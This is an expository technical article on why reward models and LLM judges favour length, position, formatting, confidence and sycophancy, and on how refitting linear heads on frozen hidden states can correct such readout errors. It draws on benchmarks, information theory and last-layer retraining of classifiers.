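# Repairing flawed reward models and AI judges with lightweight heads on frozen representations

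## Reward models, AI judges and their heads

Large language models write far more text than people can grade, so developers leave most of the grading to other models, called evaluators. The two main kinds are reward models and AI judges. A reward model is a language model with a small added component, the head, that outputs one numerical score for a prompt and response. Developers train reward models on human preferences. An AI judge is a language model prompted to compare or grade responses, and it outputs its verdict or score as text.

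These judgments shape other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training pushes a model towards responses that a reward model scores highly. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use AI judges to rank models and to label training data. An evaluator that overrates long answers therefore tends to produce models that write long answers.

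Showing that an evaluator errs is easier than finding where in the evaluator the error arises. Every evaluator first computes an internal representation of the text, which is a long list of numbers, and then turns that representation into a score or verdict, a step known as the readout. If the representation holds the right information but the readout misuses it, a new readout is enough to fix the error. If the information is missing, fixing the error requires retraining the model.

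### How a reward model computes a score

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of activations for every token, called the hidden state. The model reads from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt and response. A standard reward model scores that one vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual construction: take a trained language model and attach a linear layer that maps the final hidden state at the last token to a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) writes the same head out, in slightly different notation, as

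r = w·h + b

where h is the last token's hidden state, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. So w picks out one direction in the space of representations, and the score measures how far along that direction a response lies. The head takes the place of the layer that the language model used to choose its next word. The rest of the network is the backbone. As *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, the standard recipe discards the outputs at every other token, in training as well as in use.

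The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label saying which one an annotator chose. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

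*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave to three short answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" is wrong, but it scored 4.47. A third answer, which repeats the mistake and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer is preferred to the short wrong answer with probability σ(0.01) ≈ 0.50 and to the padded one with probability σ(−0.18) ≈ 0.46. The loss on that last pair is 0.79. If the correct answer had scored two points higher than the padded one, the loss would have been 0.13.

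Only differences between scores enter the formula, so b cancels, and so does anything else that depends on the prompt alone. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that preference data can pin down a reward only up to such a prompt-dependent shift. What remains is

r_chosen − r_rejected = w·(h_chosen − h_rejected)

and fitting the head alone is therefore logistic regression on differences between hidden states. Each pair nudges w in the direction of h_chosen − h_rejected, by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the current scores have the pair the wrong way round. Now suppose that annotators mostly chose the longer response. Whatever part of h tracks length will then build up in w, next to whatever part tracks quality, because the loss has no term that separates the two. Quality here is the core feature, the property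 that determines the right answer. Length is a spurious feature, one that merely went along with it in the training data. Ordinary training sends updates into the backbone as well, so the representation too shifts towards anything that predicts the labels.

### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

An AI judge needs no added head because it can write its verdict as text. A widely copied prompt, reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instructs the model to compare two answers without regard to their order or length, explain itself briefly, and end with A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets.

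An AI judge passes the prompt and both answers through the same kind of layer stack as a reward model. It then multiplies its normalised final hidden state, h, by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Ties aside, the verdict is A when the logit for A exceeds the logit for B, that is, when (u_A − u_B)·h > 0, where u_A and u_B are the matrix rows for the two tokens. This projection onto the vocabulary is the judge's readout, and it has the same linear form as a reward model's head, with u_A − u_B in the role of w. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) also defines the verdict as the final-layer logits over the verdict tokens, and treats it as the endpoint of many layers of computation.

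Despite this similarity, reward models and prompted judges differ in three ways. Developers fit a reward model's head to preference data, whereas a prompted judge uses the same vocabulary rows for all the text it writes, and nobody tuned them for judging. A reward model scores each response separately, but a judge that compares two answers reads both in one prompt, so their order can affect the result. Finally, a judge that writes an explanation first reads it before giving the verdict, so a mistake can enter in the explanation, well before the last projection.

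### Common flaws

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Length | An extra clause lifts the wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat from 4.47 to 4.66. |
| Position | A judge picks the first of two answers, and picks the first again after someone swaps them. |
| Formatting | A numbered list of three benefits of exercise beats one sentence naming the same three. |
| Confidence | A wrong answer stated flatly beats the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. |
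| Sycophancy | When a user suggests that modern art is lazy, a reply that opens by agreeing beats a neutral one. |

Measuring such flaws requires changing one feature while holding the rest constant. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite them back, so that both versions had passed through the same process. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Across four reward models and three commercial judges, the evaluators favoured the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1%, and they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of all comparisons. The commercial judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people split about evenly. A strong preference for a surface feature is an error only to the extent that it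 departs from what people, or the facts, support, so lists were the mildest problem for the reward models because people liked them too.

The direction of length bias varies between reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct answers to school mathematics problems, each in a concise version (about 170 words) and a padded one (about 480). An older model rewarded the padding, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised it enough to rank short wrong answers above long correct ones. In the same study, hedging a correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6% on average. Length bias also varies between judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, reports that GPT-4o-mini favours longer responses 11.3 points more than people do, and Qwen2.5-7B 1.9 points less. Position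 bias is more uniform, and the judges in that benchmark favoured the response shown first in all five languages and on all five criteria.

Lamparth and colleagues stress that these features are correlated with quality and with one another. A longer answer often contains more information, so removing every trace of length from a score can also remove something useful.

### What the benchmarks measure

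Four benchmarks recur in work on repairing evaluators, and a score on one means something rather different from a score on another.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one output follows the instruction and the other does not. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong output tends to look better. One method of building them pairs a weaker model's plain reply to the instruction with a stronger model's polished reply to a similar but different instruction. The team then discarded every candidate pair that a majority of eight ChatGPT verdicts got right, and checked the rest by hand. Accuracy below 50% on the adversarial pairs means that a judge is favoring the better-looking output over the one that follows the instruction.

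RM-Bench isolates style more cleanly. Liu and colleagues took 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect response, and wrote both responses in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Hard accuracy is measured on comparisons where the incorrect response has the richer style, Normal accuracy on those where the styles match, and Easy accuracy on those where the correct response has the richer style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports 87.6% Easy, 70.6% Normal and 42.4% Hard for a 9-billion-parameter reward model trained on a standard public preference set. The content of the responses is the same in all three figures, so the 45-point drop from Easy to Hard is due to style.

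*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests broader competence, with 1,865 prompts on factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Except on ties, an evaluator must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Ties are questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every correct answer should outscore every incorrect one, and the correct answers should get similar scores.

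*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges can tell correct answers from subtly wrong ones. It has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to difficult exam, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions, with one correct and one subtly wrong answer in each pair. Because the same model wrote both answers, style is little help in telling them apart. Judges see each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as errors. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists a further 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o did little better than guessing as a judge in 2024, but scores have risen since. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 82.1% for its own judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, and 80.0% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

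A small classifier trained on a benchmark's own labels can score well on LLMBar or RewardBench 2 just by learning to use response length. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that length alone predicts the right answer 80% of the time on adversarial LLMBar and 96% on RewardBench 2, compared with 52% on JudgeBench. An evaluator that favors long answers does badly on LLMBar, but a classifier that has only learned to pick the shorter answer does very well. High accuracy on LLMBar or RewardBench 2 is therefore evidence that a classifier has learned more than length only if length is controlled for.

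### Three places where an error can arise

The scores of the two short answers about Schrödinger's cat discussed earlier differ by 0.01. For a head of the standard form, this means w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0.01, which could happen in two very different ways, and the scores alone don't show which. The backbone may have computed almost identical hidden states for "superposition" and "entanglement", leaving a new w with almost no difference to use. Or the hidden states may differ a good deal in a direction that w ignores, in which case another w would score the correct answer well above the other.

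A readout error is a wrong judgment that a better head of the allowed kind (usually linear) could correct, because the representation holds the necessary information in a form the head can use. A representation error is one that no such head can correct, because the representation lacks the information or entangles it with something else.

An evaluator's errors may also come from its training labels, if annotators rewarded the wrong thing. Zeng and colleagues cite annotator agreement of 66% and 63% in two earlier preference datasets, compared with 94% between experts on LLMBar. Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers on hard questions tend to pick whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. In a sample of the data behind several popular reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response was formatted as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time.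 But the labels do not explain every error. For jargon the figure was only 54.4%, yet the reward models trained on that data disagreed with people about jargon in more than half of the test pairs.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how much labels can matter. An earlier reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.3% on RM-Bench Hard. The paper's new model, trained from the same base model on 26 million carefully curated pairs, scored 86.5%. Quantity was not the main cause. In a separate run, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the starting model, and reversing the labels on pairs that the curation had rejected helped. But the team retrained the whole network, so the result doesn't show whether the old model's representations already contained information that its head failed to use.

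The answer matters because some repairs take far more work than others. Reward models range from about 350 million to 340 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden state has 4,096 entries, so a linear head has 4,097 parameters, roughly one for every two million in the backbone. An engineer can fit a new head by running the frozen backbone once over some labelled examples, storing the vectors and solving a small regression. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared a classifier with 41 parameters to a fine-tuned judge, which required updating 23.6 billion weights on sixteen data-centre GPUs. If the labels are faulty, a new head fitted to them will reproduce their errors, so somebody has to collect better judgments first.

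## What a new head can and cannot change in principle

The kind of head determines how many of an evaluator's errors it can correct. A linear head can only weight the entries of the hidden state and add them up. A neural network with several layers can compute almost any function of those entries, but it needs far more labelled examples. The distinction between readout error and representation error therefore depends on which class of heads is being considered.

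### Why the amount of information is the wrong measure

Almost every hidden state would pass a test of how much information it contains about which response is better, so such a test would do little to distinguish between them. Information theory's standard measure for this is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing (here, the hidden state) reduces uncertainty about another (here, the right answer).

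Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved that vectors from BERT, an early language model, contain exactly as much information about any property of a sentence as the sentence itself. They assumed that BERT never gives two different sentences exactly the same vectors, which is a mild assumption because there are far more possible real-valued vectors than sentences. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from its vectors. Similarly, if a reward model gives different responses different hidden states, an unrestricted head could decode the text and grade it from scratch. Every error would then count as a readout error, even if the head needed to fix it might be as large as the evaluator. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract a property, but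 they left open how to measure that.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed a measure a few months earlier. Choose a class V of predictors. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average loss without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

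I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. With a smaller V, the two can differ greatly. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the cipher gets almost no usable information from it. Decrypting the message increases usable information, although no processing can increase mutual information. The layers of a language model can also make information more usable. A weighted sum of the raw tokens is a poor predictor of whether an answer is correct, but a weighted sum of later activations may be a good one.

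For a reward model, V is the set of linear heads and the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss. A head that ignores the responses gives each one a probability of one half of being preferred, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the best linear head reached an average loss of 0.40, the hidden states would hold 0.29 nats of usable information about the preference. Nonlinear heads might extract more from the same hidden states.

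Some of that information may be only about length. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended the measure to count only what a representation adds to a baseline. With length as the baseline, the extended measure captures what a head can learn about quality beyond what a word count provides.

Engineers usually choose linear heads because they take little compute and because language models seem to store many properties as directions in representation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds support for the claim that some features are directions, but not for the stronger claim that all are. Language models represent the days of the week as a circle, for example. A linear head may also be unable to read a feature that is stored linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer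 can store linearly depends on whether a linear function must also be able to read them out. Engineers therefore need to test whether quality has a readable direction in each evaluator.

### The two kinds of error, defined

Let V be a class of heads, and take the distribution of response pairs on which people will use the evaluator, each pair with its correct label. Write err(f) for the probability that head f scores the worse response at least as high as the better one. Let f₀ be the evaluator's current head and f* the head in V with the lowest error. Then

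err(f₀) = [err(f₀) − err(f*)] + err(f*)

Relative to V, a pair that f₀ gets wrong is a readout error if f* gets it right and a representation error if f* also gets it wrong. The bracketed term is the net gain from the best possible new head, which is the readout errors it fixes minus any pairs it newly gets wrong, and err(f*) is the error that remains.

The definitions refer to a whole distribution because a new head can nearly always fix a single pair. If the pair's two hidden states differ, the linear head w = h_better − h_worse ranks them correctly, because w·(h_better − h_worse) is a squared length and therefore positive, but the same head may do badly on the rest of the distribution.

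Nobody can observe f* directly, but a fitted head puts an upper limit on its error. If some head in V reaches 10% error on fresh pairs, then err(f*) is at most 10%. A failed attempt proves less, because the labels may have been too few or too unvaried. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, applied this reasoning to image classifiers that fail on unfamiliar kinds of image. They trained a network on some kinds, froze it, and fitted a new linear head on data that included the unfamiliar kind. Accuracy was about 10–15% higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to that of a network with every layer trained on all the kinds, though on a few the gap was about 5%. So most of the failures were readout errors. The same procedure did not work well on a network with only general pretraining, so training on the task had produced the useful features.

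A readout error doesn't imply that the evaluator ever used the information that the head failed to read out. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims about AI judges: that a probe can decode the preference from a hidden state, that changing the hidden state changes the verdict, and that the judge used that information to reach its verdict. Only the first has to be true for a better head to work.

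### Separate coordinates for quality and length

Suppose a hidden state has just two entries, quality q and length l, and the head has weights (1, 0.8). A short right answer with q = 1 and l = 0 scores 1, while a long wrong answer with q = 0 and l = 1.5 scores higher, at 1.2. Lowering the length weight to 0.1 changes the scores to 1 and 0.15, so the right answer ranks first. Any length weight below two thirds would fix this readout error for this pair.

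A linear head can separate quality (q) from length (l) even if the backbone doesn't store them in separate entries, because they lie in different directions. For example, if the backbone stores q + l and q − l, the faulty head has weights (0.9, 0.1) and the repaired one has weights (0.55, 0.45).

Finding the new weights requires labelled pairs in which the better answer is shorter. If the better answer is longer in every pair, quality and length weights of (1, 0.8) and (1, 0.1) both rank them all correctly. The larger length weight gives a lower Bradley-Terry loss because it widens the score gap between the better and worse answers. A new head fitted to such data would have the same flaw as the old one.

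### Quality and length merged into one number

Now suppose that the backbone keeps only the sum m = q + 0.8l. The short right answer has m = 1 and the long wrong one has m = 1.2, so a head f gets this pair right only if f(1) > f(1.2). A second pair has a short and very good answer (1.2, 0) and a long wrong one (0, 1.25). The right answer now has m = 1.2 and the wrong one has m = 1, so f must satisfy f(1.2) > f(1). No function satisfies both conditions, so every head, linear or not, gets at least one of the two pairs wrong.

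Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this defect in a tiny autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed 16 features into four dimensions. When two features A and B occupy opposite directions on one axis, the hidden state holds only the difference between them. An input with A at 0.3 and no B looks the same as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no readout can give the right value of B for both. The researchers imposed this arrangement in their main experiments, but it also emerged on its own in 13 of 240 training runs, and in 116 of 240 when A and B never occurred together in the data.

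Large evaluators probably merge features less completely, because different texts almost always get different hidden states. Suppose a second entry keeps a faint trace of quality, equal to 0.01q. The head 0.125m + 87.5 × (0.01q) then equals q + 0.1l, the repaired score. But it multiplies the second entry by 87.5, so a disturbance of 0.01 there shifts the score by 0.875, slightly more than the 0.85 that separates the right answer from the wrong one in the first pair. This may still be a readout error under the definition if the disturbances are small enough, but an engineer with a modest number of labels would have great trouble finding that head.

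A repair can sometimes use information from outside the representation. Counting the words in a response gives l, and subtracting 0.7l from m leaves q + 0.1l, which ranks both pairs correctly. This works only if the flaw can be measured without relying on the evaluator, and a bias toward confident or flattering answers is much harder to measure than a bias toward long ones.

Training can turn the case with separate coordinates into the merged one. Samanta and colleagues trained their networks to stop reporting B. When they froze the encoder, which computes the hidden state, a linear probe could still tell inputs with B from inputs without it, with an AUROC of 0.867 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking). When they also trained the encoder, at the same learning rate as the rest, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.511. Training only the other outputs could also weaken B, even with no penalty on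 B. More flexible predictors still found traces of B, so whether a head could recover it still depended on the class of heads. Ordinary reward-model training also updates the backbone and might similarly weaken features that the preference labels ignore, although an autoencoder with 16 features is weak evidence for that.

### When the right answer depends on a combination

Agreeing with the user is right when the user is right, and wrong otherwise. Let c be +1 if the user's claim is correct and −1 if it isn't. Let a be +1 for a reply that agrees and −1 for one that disagrees. The better reply is the one with a = c. A linear head on these two features gives a score of w_c·c + w_a·a. Both replies answer the same prompt, so c is the same for both and cancels:

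score(agree) − score(disagree) = 2w_a

If w_a, the head's weight on agreement, is positive, the head favours agreement in every prompt. If it is negative, the head favours disagreement in every prompt. Whether the user is right doesn't affect this preference, even though the hidden state encodes that fact in perfectly linear form. If users are right 70% of the time, the best such head always favours agreement, so it is right in 70% of cases and all its errors favour mistaken users. Balancing the labels doesn't help, because any nonzero weight then gets exactly half of the pairs right. Collecting labels only for mistaken users is worse, because a head that always favours disagreement fits those labels perfectly but is wrong whenever the user is right.

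If the hidden state also has the product a·c as a feature, a positive weight w_p on it adds 2w_p·c to the difference, which is positive when the user is right and negative when the user is wrong. A head with a hidden layer could compute the product from a and c itself, but a linear head can use it only if the backbone has already computed it.

An AI judge that reads both replies in one prompt has a single hidden state for the pair, so c doesn't cancel automatically. Let s be +1 if reply A is the one that agrees and −1 if reply B is. Reply A is better when c·s = 1, but a linear readout of c and s can get at most three of the four combinations right. Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders, a common remedy for position bias, cancels c again, so the readout can then get at most two right.

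Logicians call this kind of combination an exclusive or (XOR), and it isn't clear how often language models compute one. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that linear probes could read XORs from LLaMA-2-13B even for pairs of features with no apparent use together. One commenter tried something similar on a different model and could read each feature with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%, which a probe can reach without any XOR feature. Another argued that derived features are less salient than basic ones, meaning that hidden states vary less along them, so a fitted head would be slower to learn them. This commenter accepted that a combination could be basic if it was useful enough to the model, with truth as a candidate. That is encouraging here, because a·c represents whether the reply's stance is true. But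 an evaluator may well represent truth for plain factual claims and not for a user's half-stated opinion. Fein and colleagues list sycophancy among the reward-model biases that resist linear correction, and one possible explanation is that the models lack a feature for this product.

### Rescaling a score never reorders responses

Some repairs adjust only the evaluator's final score. If g is a strictly increasing function, g(r₁) > g(r₂) holds exactly when r₁ > r₂. Multiplying scores by a positive number, adding a constant, or squeezing them between 0 and 1 with σ therefore does not change any ranking, so best-of-N sampling picks the same response. The scores of 1 for the short right answer and 1.2 for the long wrong one can become 10 and 12, or 0.73 and 0.77, but the wrong answer still scores higher.

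The gaps between scores do change in size, and with them the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to each preference. Post-hoc calibration, which adjusts confidence after training, can therefore bring an evaluator's confidence closer to its actual accuracy without improving that accuracy. Subtracting 0.7l from a score can change the ranking, because the new score depends on the response's length as well as on its original score.

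The word "strictly" matters because scores can tie. The output layer in Samanta and colleagues' networks turns every negative score into zero. Suppressing B had made nearly all of its scores negative, so they tied. Restoring one constant broke many of those ties and raised AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815, although it could not reverse the order of any two underlying scores. An AI judge that grades on a scale of 1 to 10 also creates ties, and reading the probabilities behind its grades may break some of them.

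### The price of removing a direction

Instead of fitting a new head to preference labels, an engineer can estimate the direction along which hidden states vary with length and remove it. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, null-space projection replaces h with h − (v·h)v. For a linear head this amounts to a change of weights, because

w·(h − (v·h)v) = (w − (w·v)v)·h

Projection just before a linear head therefore can't outperform the best linear head. It is still attractive because it needs examples of long and short answers rather than judgments of quality.

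The more the length direction v overlaps with the quality direction, the more of the quality direction the projection removes. Let u be the quality direction, also of length 1, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between u and v. After the projection, the squared length of what remains of u is 1 − ρ². A slanted (oblique) projection can remove v completely and leave u untouched, but Samanta and colleagues prove that it must then stretch some other direction by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), along with any noise in that direction.

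| Overlap ρ | Quality signal left by ordinary projection | Minimum stretching if all of it is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 14% | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0% | impossible |

In their networks with A and B on one axis, removing B's direction reduced detection of B to chance, as intended, but also more than doubled the average squared error in reconstructing A.

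Overlap can also come from the data. *LEACE* (2023), a method for erasing concepts, rests on a proof that no linear classifier can detect a concept if and only if every class has the same average feature vector. Erasing length this way means making the average hidden state of long answers equal to that of short ones. If long answers are also better on average, part of the difference between those averages reflects quality, and the erasure removes that part too. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes the same problem in a system that screens job applications. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so erasing gender from the representation of a CV can damage the prediction of profession. The paper proposes an oblique projection that erases the concept while keeping the representation's covariance with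 the label unchanged. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) instead confines the edits to the region that natural representations occupy.

The choice of projection matters less if a new head is trained afterwards. Holstege and colleagues prove that any two projections that remove the same subspace lead to identical predictions after a linear head is refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). A careful choice of projection helps when the old head stays in place or the new head is regularised. A head with thousands of weights and few labels generally needs regularisation.

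### How many labels a head needs

A linear head with 4,096 weights can almost always rank every pair in a set of at most 4,096 to match its label, even if the labels are random. A perfect fit to so few pairs therefore doesn't show whether the hidden states contain information about quality.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how the error of a refitted last layer depends on the ratio δ = d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of labels. Their model has two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud whose centre lies a distance s from the midpoint between them, and a linear head fitted by least squares. For classes of equal size and δ below 1, the error rate approaches

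Q( s²√(1 − δ) / √(δ + s²) )

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Take s = 2 and d = 4,096. With unlimited labels the error is 2.3%. With about 41,000 labels it is 3.1%, with 8,200 it is 9.1%, and with 4,550 it is 28%. The hidden states are equally informative in all four cases, so an engineer who stopped at 4,550 labels could easily mistake a readout error for a representation error.

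Real hidden states vary more along some directions than others, so a head that concentrates on the main ones can get by with far fewer examples. In two image-classification tests, Stromberg and colleagues found that two or three directions held 99% of the variance, and that using the number of those directions in place of d gave better guidance on how to weight the labels. But such a head may miss a necessary feature, since the difference between a right answer and a subtly wrong one could lie in the remaining 1%, like the faint trace of quality in the merged example.

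A richer class of heads needs more labels. If the engineer doesn't know which entries of the hidden state to combine, a head could catch combinations such as a·c by taking every product of two entries as an input, which for 4,096 entries means about 8.4 million weights. Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. Their bound on the error in estimating usable information from n examples grows with the complexity of V and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. Adding heads to the class can therefore lower err(f*) and still leave the engineer with a worse head.

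### What identifiability theorems promise

The worked examples relied on someone already knowing which feature was quality and which was length. Identifiability theory concerns when data alone can determine the hidden factors that produced them. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves two identifiability results for reward models.

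One result applies when the spurious feature can be measured through a known surrogate S, such as response length. It assumes that the observed text is an invertible function of latent factors. Some of these, the spurious factors, depend on S, and the rest, which the paper calls bias-free, are independent of it. S must also influence the spurious factors enough that any set of factor values whose definition involves them has different probabilities under at least two values of S. Under these assumptions, a model that reproduces the joint distribution of text and S recovers the bias-free factors up to an invertible transformation.

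The other result requires several annotators but no surrogate. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of some subset of the latent factors, plus noise, and that both the factors and the annotators' weights vary enough to cover every direction. The data then almost surely determine the factors that all the annotators share, again up to an invertible transformation. These shared factors are the bias-free ones only if every bias-free factor influences every annotator and no spurious factor influences all of them.

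These guarantees are narrower than the word "bias-free" suggests. In the result for known surrogates, "bias-free" means independent of S, so if longer answers really are more informative, the method discards the informativeness that goes with length as spurious. Recovery up to an invertible transformation also preserves mutual information but not usable information. An invertible map can scramble factors so that no linear head can read them, and the paper accordingly uses a small neural network as its reward model. The theorems also do not apply to a frozen evaluator, because the method trains a new encoder, built on BERT, to reconstruct the text and keep part of its representation independent of S.

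The experiments used shortcuts that the team had planted. In shoe reviews where mentions of colour went with positive labels and mentions of size with negative ones, worst-case accuracy was 0.60 for the new method and 0.31 for an ordinary reward model on BERT's representations. The new method also did better in a test with planted flattery. On synthetic data with known factors, the recovered factors matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match.

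No choice of head or encoder can get around the condition on shared spurious factors. Ng and colleagues note that a spurious factor that sways every annotator is indistinguishable from a genuine one. If everyone who labels the data prefers a confident tone, the labels alone cannot be used to separate confidence from quality. Separating them requires other evidence, such as a check on which answers are correct.

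## Retraining the last layer of classifiers that learned a shortcut

Repairing a biased network by replacing only its last layer took its present form in 2022, in research on classifiers. Engineers had refitted last layers for years, mostly to adapt a network to a new task. The 2022 research claimed that a network that had clearly learned the wrong rule had often learned the right features too. Classifiers suit tests of this claim because a researcher can plant a shortcut (a spurious feature that the classifier comes to rely on), label that feature in every example, and measure how much of the damage a new last layer undoes.

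Shortcuts also arise when nobody has deliberately put them in the data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives examples from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Most of its butterfly pictures also contain flowers, and most of its pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding the fish. Networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays have relied on metal tokens that differ between hospitals.

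Waterbirds, the standard dataset with a planted shortcut, consists of pictures of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. Only 240 images are mismatched, and 56 of those show waterbirds on land, the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of such data and wrong on every mismatched image. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the classifier handles worst.

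### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues called their method Deep Feature Reweighting. It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the original data in the ordinary way, by minimising the average loss.
2. Take some examples that the network did not train on, labelled for both the class and the shortcut. Keep all of the smallest group and a random sample of equal size from each other group.
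3. Run the frozen network over these examples, store the vectors that enter its last layer, and rescale each entry to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Throw away the old last layer and fit a logistic regression to the stored vectors, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that drives many of them to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the sampling and fitting ten times and average the weights.

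The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty. On Waterbirds, the balanced set has about 500 images and each vector has 2,048 entries, so a linear layer can fit almost any labels. Worst-group accuracy on new images was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it.

The team tested the method on two image tasks and two text tasks. In CelebA, the classifier predicts whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond, and the shortcut is gender, since blond men make up only 1% of the training data. In MultiNLI, it predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither, and the shortcut is words such as "never", which tend to appear in contradictions. In CivilComments, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is whether the comment mentions a demographic group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with mean accuracy in brackets.

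| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 92.9 (94.2) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.3 (91.3) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 74.7 (82.1) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 70.1 (87.2) | 69.9 (88.9) |

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) was the strongest existing method. It trains every layer to reduce the loss on the worst group, and it needs shortcut labels for the entire training set. The new last layer scored within three points of Group DRO on every dataset and slightly higher on two, and it needed shortcut labels only for a much smaller validation set.

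The repair lowers mean accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points. This is expected, because the mean weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer. The text results, which are closer to what evaluators do, are weaker than the image results. On MultiNLI, the worst group's accuracy after the repair is about seven points below the mean, which leaves little room for any repair to improve it further. On CivilComments, it is still 17 points below, and Group DRO does no better.

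With a few hundred labels, retraining more of the network did not help. Reinitialising the last two layers and fitting them to the balanced data left worst-group accuracy unchanged on Waterbirds and lowered it by a point on CelebA. Retraining all layers from scratch gave 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. Fine-tuning a whole ImageNet-trained network on the same balanced data was a fairer comparison, and it reached 89.3% and 84.4%, still below the results from retraining only the last layer.

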